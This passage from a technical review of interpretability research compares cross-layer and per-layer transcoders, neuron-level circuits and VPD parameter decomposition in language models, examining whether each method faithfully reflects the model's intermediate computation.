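The tanh further reduces the penalty for writing to extra layers. Suppose c is 2 and the feature's strength is 1. Writing to one layer incurs a penalty of λ tanh(2), or 0.96λ, and writing to two incurs λ tanh(2.83), or 0.99λ. A separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.96λ. In CLTs that keep only the k largest features, a selected feature can write to more layers with no added sparsity penalty.

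Lange and colleagues argue that shortcuts can be practical for a CLT, even though a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. A CLT already needs active features in the early layers to predict the early MLP outputs, and these features can also write to later layers with little added penalty. A large lookup table also incurs little penalty if only a few of its entries are active at once, because inactive features add nothing. The main limits are the size of the dictionary and how well the table works on inputs it was not trained on.

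Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the decoder lengths for each layer instead of joining the vectors, so that nine layers would count as 9. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3, had tried this and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. It also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

The tanh may explain why the change had so little effect. In the example above, adding the lengths would raise the penalty for writing to two layers from λ tanh(2.83) to λ tanh(4), or from 0.993λ to 0.999λ. Using a second feature would still incur a far larger penalty. Summing the lengths might matter only for weak features, or with a penalty that does not level off. Hansen also compared only the number of active features per layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the CLTs skipped fewer steps.

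Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, limiting each feature to five layers would require about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. Features could still skip steps within those five layers, and a feature that does persist across more layers would need several copies. Lange and colleagues have not systematically tested any of these remedies.

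### Signs of skipping in language models

If CLTs move computation into early features, they should have more active features in early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. Lange and colleagues trained the layers jointly in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the cross-layer connections, though it could also reflect real features that persist or that several layers build together.

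They also built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, including memorised texts, invented prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet, and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The total grew roughly evenly through the model with PLTs, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT. This comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2, because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

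Zhuo and colleagues found a different pattern in November 2026 with Cross-Layer TopK, which let their CLT divide its 360 active features per token unevenly among the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. The layer with the most active features was layer 16, with 14.4 on average, and not one of the first layers. They compared this distribution with the errors of a CLT that had exactly ten active features in every layer:

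| Layers | Variance unexplained with ten features per layer | Active features with Cross-Layer TopK |
|---|---|---|
| First few | About 5–12% | More than their low error would suggest, such as 13.8 in layer 3 |
| 15–19 | Over 40% | Most of these layers have 12–14 |
| 36 (last) | Under 4% | 0.9 |

From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active features tracked each layer's difficulty, with a correlation of 0.85. The first layers did not fit this pattern. Like Lange and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues suggest this is because early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. In a CLT with the older JumpReLU design, the number of active features varied much more between layers, from 1.4 to 28.5, but peaked in the same layer.

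The incentive to use early features thus seems real, but it competes with the need to reconstruct difficult layers. The spread of features across layers is only an indirect sign of skipped steps. Compared with using ten features in every layer, Cross-Layer TopK reduced the unexplained variance from 27.6% to 27.1% and raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Neither measure can detect a shortcut that predicts the right activations, so both could improve even if the CLT had not become more faithful.

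Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case of skipping in their graphs for the Copenhagen analogy. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of features then reinforced each other through several layers. The CLT graph did not show this reinforcement. They say that if it also happens in the model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

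CLTs do keep some intermediate steps. The CLT that Hanna and colleagues used on Gemma 2 2B included Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing in the same model shows both the Texas step and direct paths from Dallas to Austin. A model may well use both routes, so a direct path in a CLT graph could be a real shortcut or one that the CLT introduced.

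### Two accounts of the MIT licence

In Lange and colleagues' most detailed example, Gemma 2 2B has memorised a passage from the MIT licence, a short text attached to a lot of software. The passage includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability after "and/or".

With PLTs, two groups of late features produce this prediction. One promotes every form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The "sell" features depend partly on the software-licence context and partly on direct links from words in the licence. On this account, the model applies its general knowledge of English, and memorisation adds a small correction.

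The CLT also has an important feature for "sell" and one that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense features. The CLT graph therefore looks like pure memorisation.

They checked the present-tense features on 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Moderate suppression of the features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, the same intervention moved the prediction towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

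This is good evidence that the CLT missed a direction that affects the model's choice of verb form, including in the memorised text. It does not settle how the model recalls the licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate structure in the PLTs would be spurious. One reader suggested that this CLT might simply have missed one middle-layer feature. Lange replied that the sparsity penalty should make such omissions systematic, and that the team was working on more examples. Lange also mentions an unexplained finding that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest for a lookup table.

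The hand-built network is also limited as evidence because it has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table needs very few entries. A language model may have too many possible combinations for a lookup table, and a CLT might have to keep the intermediate steps. The network also has no attention, which Lange and colleagues did not examine.

### What perturbation tests find

Ameisen and colleagues tested their CLTs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the attribution graphs' predictions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph, including indirect paths, predicted the size of the change better than either its direct link to the output or its strength.

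They then compared the graph's influence between pairs of features with how much the later feature changed when they removed the earlier one. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects in the right order. This is encouraging, but the test ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

Some of the agreement also follows from the method. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C, which promotes a word. B reads the residual stream directly, and A's decoder determines what the researchers remove from that stream, so with attention frozen, reducing A is almost certain to reduce B. Ameisen and colleagues say this link is confirmed "for free". Testing whether C and the word change as predicted is more informative, because those effects depend on how the model itself responds.

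A broader test compares the original model with the local replacement model, whose error terms give both the same starting activations. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and measured how each one's activations moved. One layer later, the two movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent because two movements of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

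The differences grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the movement gradually became less accurate, while its size sometimes became completely wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing normalisation causes much of the error in size. In the original model, normalisation can shrink a disturbance as it passes through layers, but the local replacement model uses a fixed divisor.

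PLTs did about as well as CLTs in this test. The PLTs' error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers. If the CLTs had skipped most of the model's intermediate steps, they would probably have done clearly worse when the researchers disturbed activations halfway through, so the result is evidence against very widespread skipping. But it is an average over many changes and could hide serious errors in particular circuits.

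Ameisen and colleagues' individual case studies were more successful than these averages suggest, partly because the tests were less demanding. The researchers usually changed several related features at once, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the layer where the intervention worked best. They often had to set a feature's activation well below zero to change the output. They conclude that their accounts may be right at a coarse level but are much less reliable for predicting effects many layers later.

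Intervening on a CLT feature can also count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the output of layer 2 causes the output of layer 3. If a researcher adds both of the feature's vectors while the model runs, layer 3 receives the added vector and also responds to the change in layer 2. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally after that. The model can't respond in the fixed layers, so the test can't show whether the CLT has the right steps there.

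### What counts as faithful

Researchers who study these faults do not all mean the same thing by "faithful". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation matches the model's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which it also matches the model's intermediate activations. Both can be approximate, and both depend on the data used for the comparison.

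The XOR network shows that a transcoder may match the model's activations and still not compute the way the model does. A one-step version could have the original's four first-layer neurons and the four lookup units, which write i directly.

| What has to match the original | Does the one-step version match? |
|---|---|
| Outputs on the 16 training inputs | Yes |
| Activations after each layer on those inputs | Yes |
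| Outputs on new inputs | Yes for all inputs between −1 and 1, but not always outside that range |
| Outputs after someone removes e, f, g and h before the second layer | No |

For example, when a = b = 1, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the original gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. After the removal in the last row, the original always gives 0, but the one-step version still gives the correct answer.

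One reader of Lange and colleagues' work asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1, and argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs. Another asked whether a missing step matters if a single layer can do the whole task. Lange agrees that testing new inputs is useful, but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, one program could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. They would give the same answers on every input, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. For Lange, the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction is not enough for that.

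These positions are closer than they look. Removing a feature from the middle of a model gives the later layers an input they would not normally get, so predicting the effect also means predicting behavior on new inputs, but for part of the model. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers can ignore any difference between the transcoder's computation and the model's that never affects those answers, but someone who plans to edit or monitor an intermediate step needs that step to exist in the model.

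Drori's test in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* shows how a circuit can fail on new inputs. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. Drori searched for small circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many circuits almost always chose the wrong word. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because their pruning does not directly optimise the model's predictions, but wants someone to check whether they also fail on unseen prompts.

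The result of an intervention test also depends on what replaces the removed parts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of equally large circuits, made by editing known ones, and tests whether the circuit that scores higher on a standard faithfulness metric also better reproduces the model's behaviour on new examples. In one set of comparisons on the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the removed parts took values from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they were set to zero. In the pairs ranked wrongly with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on the new examples by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

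## Do learned features explain more than the model's own neurons?

Researchers turned to dictionaries and transcoders because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Some now argue that this was premature, and that neurons are good enough units if one looks only at the strongly active ones and measures their effects well. Neurons need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and are certainly part of the model. On this view, a transcoder is worth training only if it explains something that neurons cannot.

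### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron or feature contributed to this preference. They kept the top contributors, set all the others to their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. They also tested removing only the top contributors.

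Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units inside the MLP and found equally good circuits that were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the non-linear function acts separately on each hidden unit, but not on each output coordinate, which makes the network more likely to align its features with the hidden units.

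They also replaced integrated gradients, the usual method for estimating each unit's effect, with their own method, RelP. Integrated gradients averages slopes over several steps and took ten backward passes, while RelP takes one. RelP freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation and the curved part of each MLP, much as a local replacement model does, and then multiplies each unit's activation by its slope. Neurons in current models multiply two numbers, so this calculation would count the product twice. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each number by its slope and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP halves the slopes to get back to 6.

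With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons reproduced almost the whole preference, and removing them almost eliminated it. SAE circuits of the same quality were no smaller. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons also came close to SAE features. The connections were less compact, since preserving 80% of the preference took about 100,000 links among the top 1,000 neurons.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example, in which the model has to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions made sense. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Anthropic's earlier study, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital"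 neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This shows that neurons can reveal an intermediate step without a learned dictionary. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The numerical comparison was with SAEs, so it leaves open whether transcoders would have done better.

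### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

An MLP already has the form of a dictionary. Each neuron has a strength and a direction that it writes, and the output is the weighted sum. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore put neurons through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They tested five models, using either all the neurons or only the ten most active on each token. These are some of the results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

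| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Neurons of an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a unit's activity from its description | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of classifiers built on a few units | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders have only a limited advantage. The last column weakens this conclusion, because a difference of a few hundredths between the other methods is little evidence if an untrained model scores 0.80 on the classification test. The top ten neurons also explain only 16% of the variance, so most of the MLP's output comes from neurons this method leaves out.

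One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The researcher judged 27 of the transcoder features interpretable, compared with 15 SAE features, 14 ordinary neurons and 18 neurons from the top-ten version. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features for particular words or punctuation. All four had a similar number of features for broader concepts, between 8 and 11.

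Ye and colleagues then compared the directions that neurons and transcoder features write. Of the 16,384 transcoder features, 66% had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron, and only 3.2% closely matched a neuron, with a similarity above 0.9. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated concepts that the neurons mix together or had learned features that the model does not use.

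### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski took up this question in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Comparing a transcoder feature with a neuron requires knowing which direction the neuron reads, and this is not obvious in current models because each neuron reads two:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = σ(g) · u

Here a is the neuron's activation, and σ is a smooth relative of the ReLU, so σ(g) is close to g when g is large and close to 0 when g is very negative. Strong activations therefore usually occur when g is positive, and then a ≈ g · u. The direction in which the input changes a fastest is

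u · w_gate + g · w_up

If g is 5 and u is 4, this is 5w_up + 4w_gate, which is close to the direction of w_up + w_gate. If u is −4 instead, it is 5w_up − 4w_gate, which is close to the direction of w_up − w_gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. The unit for positive activations has w_up + w_gate as its effective encoder and writes the neuron's output direction. The unit for negative activations has w_up − w_gate as its effective encoder and writes the opposite direction. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly matched this prediction.

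They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Both thresholds are far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

In 7 of 13 open transcoders, neuron features accounted for over half of all feature activity in the second half of the model. The share ranged from 14%, in Qwen 3 1.7B, to 59%. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues finding few close matches, because they counted features in the dictionary rather than how often those features were active. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 7% of the dictionary in later layers but 53% of the activity. In earlier layers they made up only 22% of the activity, so the case for using neurons directly is weaker there.

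### Do the other features match the model?

A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of its active features' contributions, so one can check how much each kind of feature contributes to the match with the MLP's Jacobian. Olah had proposed matching Jacobians to train better transcoders, whereas Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them to examine transcoders that were already trained. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. Most other layers showed the same pattern.

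Neuron features have an advantage in this test because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. But a feature that correctly represented a concept spread over many neurons should also match part of that sum. The low score is therefore evidence that many of the other features do not reflect how the layer responds to small changes. The score does not measure how the layer responds to large changes, such as removing a concept.

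Another test is whether features recur when training is repeated with a different random seed. Many SAE features do not recur. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seeds and kept the 64 strongest features on each token. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other run.

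| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Features that are both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest transcoder, 78% of the recurring features were neuron features. A transcoder about 30 times larger had only a little over twice as many recurring features. The million-feature version had about 22,000, close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer.

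This result depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 recurring features but only about 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features were of some other kind. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not identify these other features, which may be the best candidates for real structure that single neurons do not capture. Because they also recur, seed stability alone does not favour neurons.

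The starting weights explain part of the instability. In transcoders that keep the strongest 64 features, features that match neurons end training almost at right angles to their random starting directions. The other features stay closer to theirs, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, so a new seed gives different features. In the JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features in use moved substantially, whether or not they matched neurons.

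Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried neuron initialisation, which starts each feature's encoder at a neuron's effective encoder plus a little noise, and its decoder at zero. After training, 92% of encoders still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Neuron initialisation also reached the same loss faster and left fewer features unused. Very different sets of features can therefore reconstruct the MLP about equally well. Since many features stay close to where they started, a close match with neurons is better evidence after a random start than after neuron initialisation.

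### Features for addition

Feucht and colleagues previously traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same small part of the residual stream. They found 87 in an open transcoder with 131,072 features, and about 50 in each of two others. Sixty-three of the 87 closely matched the output direction of one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 matched less well.

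| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |
| The 63 that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 | Hardly changed |

Removing the 24 weaker matches together with the 63 lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, so the weaker matches carry information that the model can use when the main features are missing. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training because removing them alone has no effect. The experiment shows that neuron features matter for addition, but not that they account for the whole effect.

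They found a similar overlap for a task in which the model tracks how many characters it has written on a line. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest counting features had a matching neuron that was most active at about the same position. But in a wider search over all 34 layers, only 27 of the 142 features that peaked at some position in the line were neuron features. This search used a loose filter that also let in features without a sharp peak.

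### What transcoders add

Transcoders reconstruct an MLP's output much better than the MLP itself does when only its strongest neurons are kept. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons made a worse replacement model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for Gemma 3 4B, where keeping only the strongest neurons gave an error larger than the variance of the MLP's output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. This brought the KL divergence from the original model below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still higher. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because they trained the map, but not the transcoders, partly to reduce this divergence. Similar training lowered a skip transcoder's KL divergence in the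 joint study by Anthropic and others. The result shows that the strongest neurons carry most of the information needed for the model's predictions, but a transcoder trained the same way might do as well or better.

Neurons did at least as well as transcoders on the 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. With one unit per task in Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 tasks, transcoders did better on 18, and the rest were ties. The tasks where transcoders consistently did better involved recognising pairs of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test with 1,500 pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors".

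They chose the single best unit for each pair and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. The text did for 75.6% of the pairs with the transcoder and for almost none with neurons. Yet classifiers built on neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, meaning they ranked a text with the pair above one without it 98.8% of the time. A unit can therefore be very useful for a classification task without representing what is being classified. This also weakens the evidence from the 113 tasks, where neurons may have won by picking up related signals.

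The advantage on word pairs depends on the transcoder's training. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained to work even when cut down to smaller sizes found 21.7% of the pairs, while an ordinary one found only 2.6%, even though the two had similar classification scores.

Transcoder features also keep their meaning better than neurons do when they are only weakly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and asked it which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many SAE features, which are also learned, make sense only at high strengths.

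*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives further evidence in favour of learned features. It describes transcoders that capture only what changed when a 7-billion-parameter model learned to reason at length. The transcoders' features scored higher than MLP neurons on automated interpretability tests.

A translation prompt shows how a transcoder can separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to words that look or sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder had two features whose strongest examples contained only the word "red". The output direction of one of them was roughly

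0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colour words) + smaller amounts of two other neurons

This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The feature seems to use the colour neuron to separate "red" from "transparent", as one would hope if the model represents concepts by combining neurons. But a different transcoder for the same layer had no such feature on this prompt and kept the mixture of "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski found the example by hand and are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

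### Cross-layer features and larger MLPs

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that write more to later layers tend to resemble neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer. They suggest that the connections across layers may not be faithful to the model. However, a feature that several layers do build together would also look unlike any single neuron. Distinguishing these explanations would require interventions on the model. The two CLTs are also small, with at most 32,768 features per layer.

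Most of the other results come from dense models, which use all of their neurons on every token. Many of the largest open models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs and uses only a few for each token. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two features per neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on such a layer and found that the transcoders' neuron features covered 26% of the neurons, or 44% with neuron initialisation. They advise against using transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models.

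Neurons in these models may also be more specific. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron's strongest example contained the right word pair in 20.1% of cases, compared with less than 1% in the dense models. That is close to the 21.7% for the better of the two Qwen 3 4B transcoders, but far below the 75.6% transcoder result for Gemma 3 4B.

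## Parameter components and transcoders compared on one model

After decomposing their 67-million-parameter model with VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on it and compared the two methods on its four MLPs. In the main test, they replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's loss rose. VPD ran each MLP with only the subcomponents it had marked as needed, while the transcoders replaced the MLPs' outputs with predictions of them. VPD did better when each method was trained in its usual way, but it was no longer clearly better when the team trained both on the same objective.

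VPD's inventors ran this comparison, and they trained VPD on about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps with 64 texts of 512 tokens each) but each transcoder on 500 million. The transcoders are still unlikely to be badly designed, because Bart Bussmann, who trained them, had co-invented their activation rule, BatchTopK. This rule keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch, so a difficult token can have more active features than an easy one.

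### What counts as one active unit

A fair comparison must allow each method the same number of active units per token, but the methods' units differ in size. A PLT feature writes to one MLP's output, while a CLT feature can write to several. A VPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, and each MLP has two, so producing one output takes subcomponents from both. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways: active units per module (a layer for transcoders, a matrix for VPD), active units that contribute to one MLP output, and total parameters in the active units.

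The choice makes a large difference. Suppose every method has 16 active units per module. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons, which gives roughly these totals:

| Way of counting | PLTs | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per module | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Units behind one MLP output | 16 | 16 in the first layer, 64 in the last | 32 |
| Parameters in all active units | 98,000 | 172,000 | 492,000 |

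A PLT feature has 1,536 parameters (768 to read and 768 to write), while an MLP subcomponent has 3,840. Of the three ways to measure how much is active, counting parameters is therefore the least favourable to VPD. VPD still raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same active amount on all three measures. The transcoders had between 8 and 64 active features per layer.

None of the counts includes VPD's importance predictor, the network that determines which subcomponents are needed. A PLT feature's activation is computed from the stream at one token, using the feature's own 768 encoder weights. The importance predictor is far larger and takes the whole text as input. Selecting subcomponents with this extra information may be part of the reason VPD needs fewer active units.

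### Training both methods on the same objective

VPD's training compares the model's final output before and after masking, which is close to what the test measures. A standard transcoder is trained to reproduce each MLP's output, including variation that later layers don't use. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this makes the main comparison somewhat unfair to transcoders, so they trained new PLTs and CLTs end to end, using the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with its MLPs replaced.

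End-to-end training requires choosing each transcoder's input. In the error-propagating version, each transcoder receives the residual stream with the errors introduced by earlier transcoders. In the clean-input version, it receives the residual stream from the original model. In the single-layer version, only one MLP is replaced at a time. Transcoders that copied every MLP perfectly would do equally well in all three versions, so the team also tested each transcoder in versions it had not been trained on. The table gives the increase in loss.

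| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| PLTs, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with clean inputs |
| PLTs, clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with errors propagating |
| PLTs, single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | – | 0.32–0.42 in all three versions |

With matched training and testing, the best transcoders beat VPD. For example, clean-input PLTs with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the same kind of PLT did about ten times worse when its input stream contained other transcoders' errors. CLTs showed the same pattern.

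VPD remains stable. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the transcoders' failures to how error-propagating PLTs learn. Each one learns both what its MLP does and how to compensate for the particular mistakes of the PLTs before it, so its corrections do harm when those mistakes are absent. VPD has less opportunity to learn such corrections because its training masks a different random selection of matrices at every step. Its components also pass through the original network's non-linear functions. The team regards VPD's higher loss in some of the matched tests as an expected consequence of its faithfulness.

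The evidence doesn't fully support that interpretation. A method that copies each MLP's steps should be stable, but so should one that accurately reproduces each MLP's output through different steps. The test can therefore reveal that a replacement is unfaithful, but stability doesn't show that it is faithful. The test also covers only transcoders trained end to end. Most published attribution graphs use transcoders trained on the original model's activations, and that training doesn't reward them for correcting one another's errors.

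VPD does not train on intermediate activations, so it could match the final output while getting the intermediate steps badly wrong. To check this, the team trained another decomposition with an added penalty on errors in the intermediate activations. The penalty lowered that error only from 0.41 to 0.33, which suggests that ordinary VPD is already about as accurate on intermediate activations as this kind of decomposition can be.

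### How much of the model the pieces preserve

The rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Bushnaq and colleagues also report "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached the masked model's loss. If the original first reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, a masked model with that loss has recovered 11.8%.

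These figures cover all 24 decomposed matrices, including those in the attention layers. The remainder that the subcomponents do not cover is left out.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
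| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% figure shows that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights, but it comes from using all of them on every token, which doesn't simplify the model. Random masks also leave many unneeded subcomponents partly on. The short description uses about 205 subcomponents per token, and its figure is 11.8%.

The measure exaggerates small differences near the end of training, when the loss hardly changes. Here, a 0.01 rise in loss counts as losing almost 18% of the compute. The model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter, so its loss had probably been almost flat for some time.

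This also limits comparisons between models. Suppose two masked models each have a loss 0.1 above their original's. If one original was still improving quickly when training stopped, it may have passed that loss 80% of the way through training, which gives a score of 80%. If the other had levelled off, it may have passed it at 20%, which gives a much lower score for the same damage. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure, 10% for an SAE with 16 million features at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's 8–27% looks better, especially as it covers the whole network, but this is weak evidence that VPD is the better method, because the two models differ enormously in size and, the team warns, may not have been trained equally efficiently.

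The VPD results also contain an unexplained difference. Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above 0 raised the loss by 0.23 when the team masked all 24 matrices, but by 0.32–0.42 in the transcoder comparison, which concerned only the MLPs. Masking fewer matrices would normally raise the loss less, so the two evaluations probably differ in some other way, and their losses should not be compared directly.

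### Finding the intruder

To test whether the units make sense, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one intruder on which it was not, then asked it to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If a unit responds only to opening brackets, for example, a text without one should stand out. The team took each intruder from the texts of another unit that is active about equally often, so that the model could not rely on how common a pattern was.

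VPD's interpretability score improved greatly when the team counted subcomponents as active only if their importance was above 0.1. The subcomponents then scored about as well as standard PLTs and CLTs, and better than transcoders trained end to end. The end-to-end transcoders that beat VPD on loss were therefore harder to interpret than VPD's subcomponents.

The threshold is reasonable, because dropping the weak importances raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. BatchTopK similarly removes weak activations from transcoders. But VPD would have scored noticeably worse without the threshold, and by VPD's own criterion the subcomponent does matter on the texts with those weak importances.

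The test also measures something slightly different for each method. A transcoder feature's activity depends on how far the input points along the direction the feature reads. For VPD, the judge sees texts on which a separate predictor predicts that the subcomponent is necessary. A subcomponent may respond strongly to a text and still be unnecessary because later parts of the network suppress its effect. Response strength and predicted importance often agree, as they do for one subcomponent that matters mainly on verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it responds strongly to "do" and the first "like", and its importance is 1 on both. It responds weakly to the second "like", which is not a verb, and its importance there is 0.

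### What happens to spare capacity

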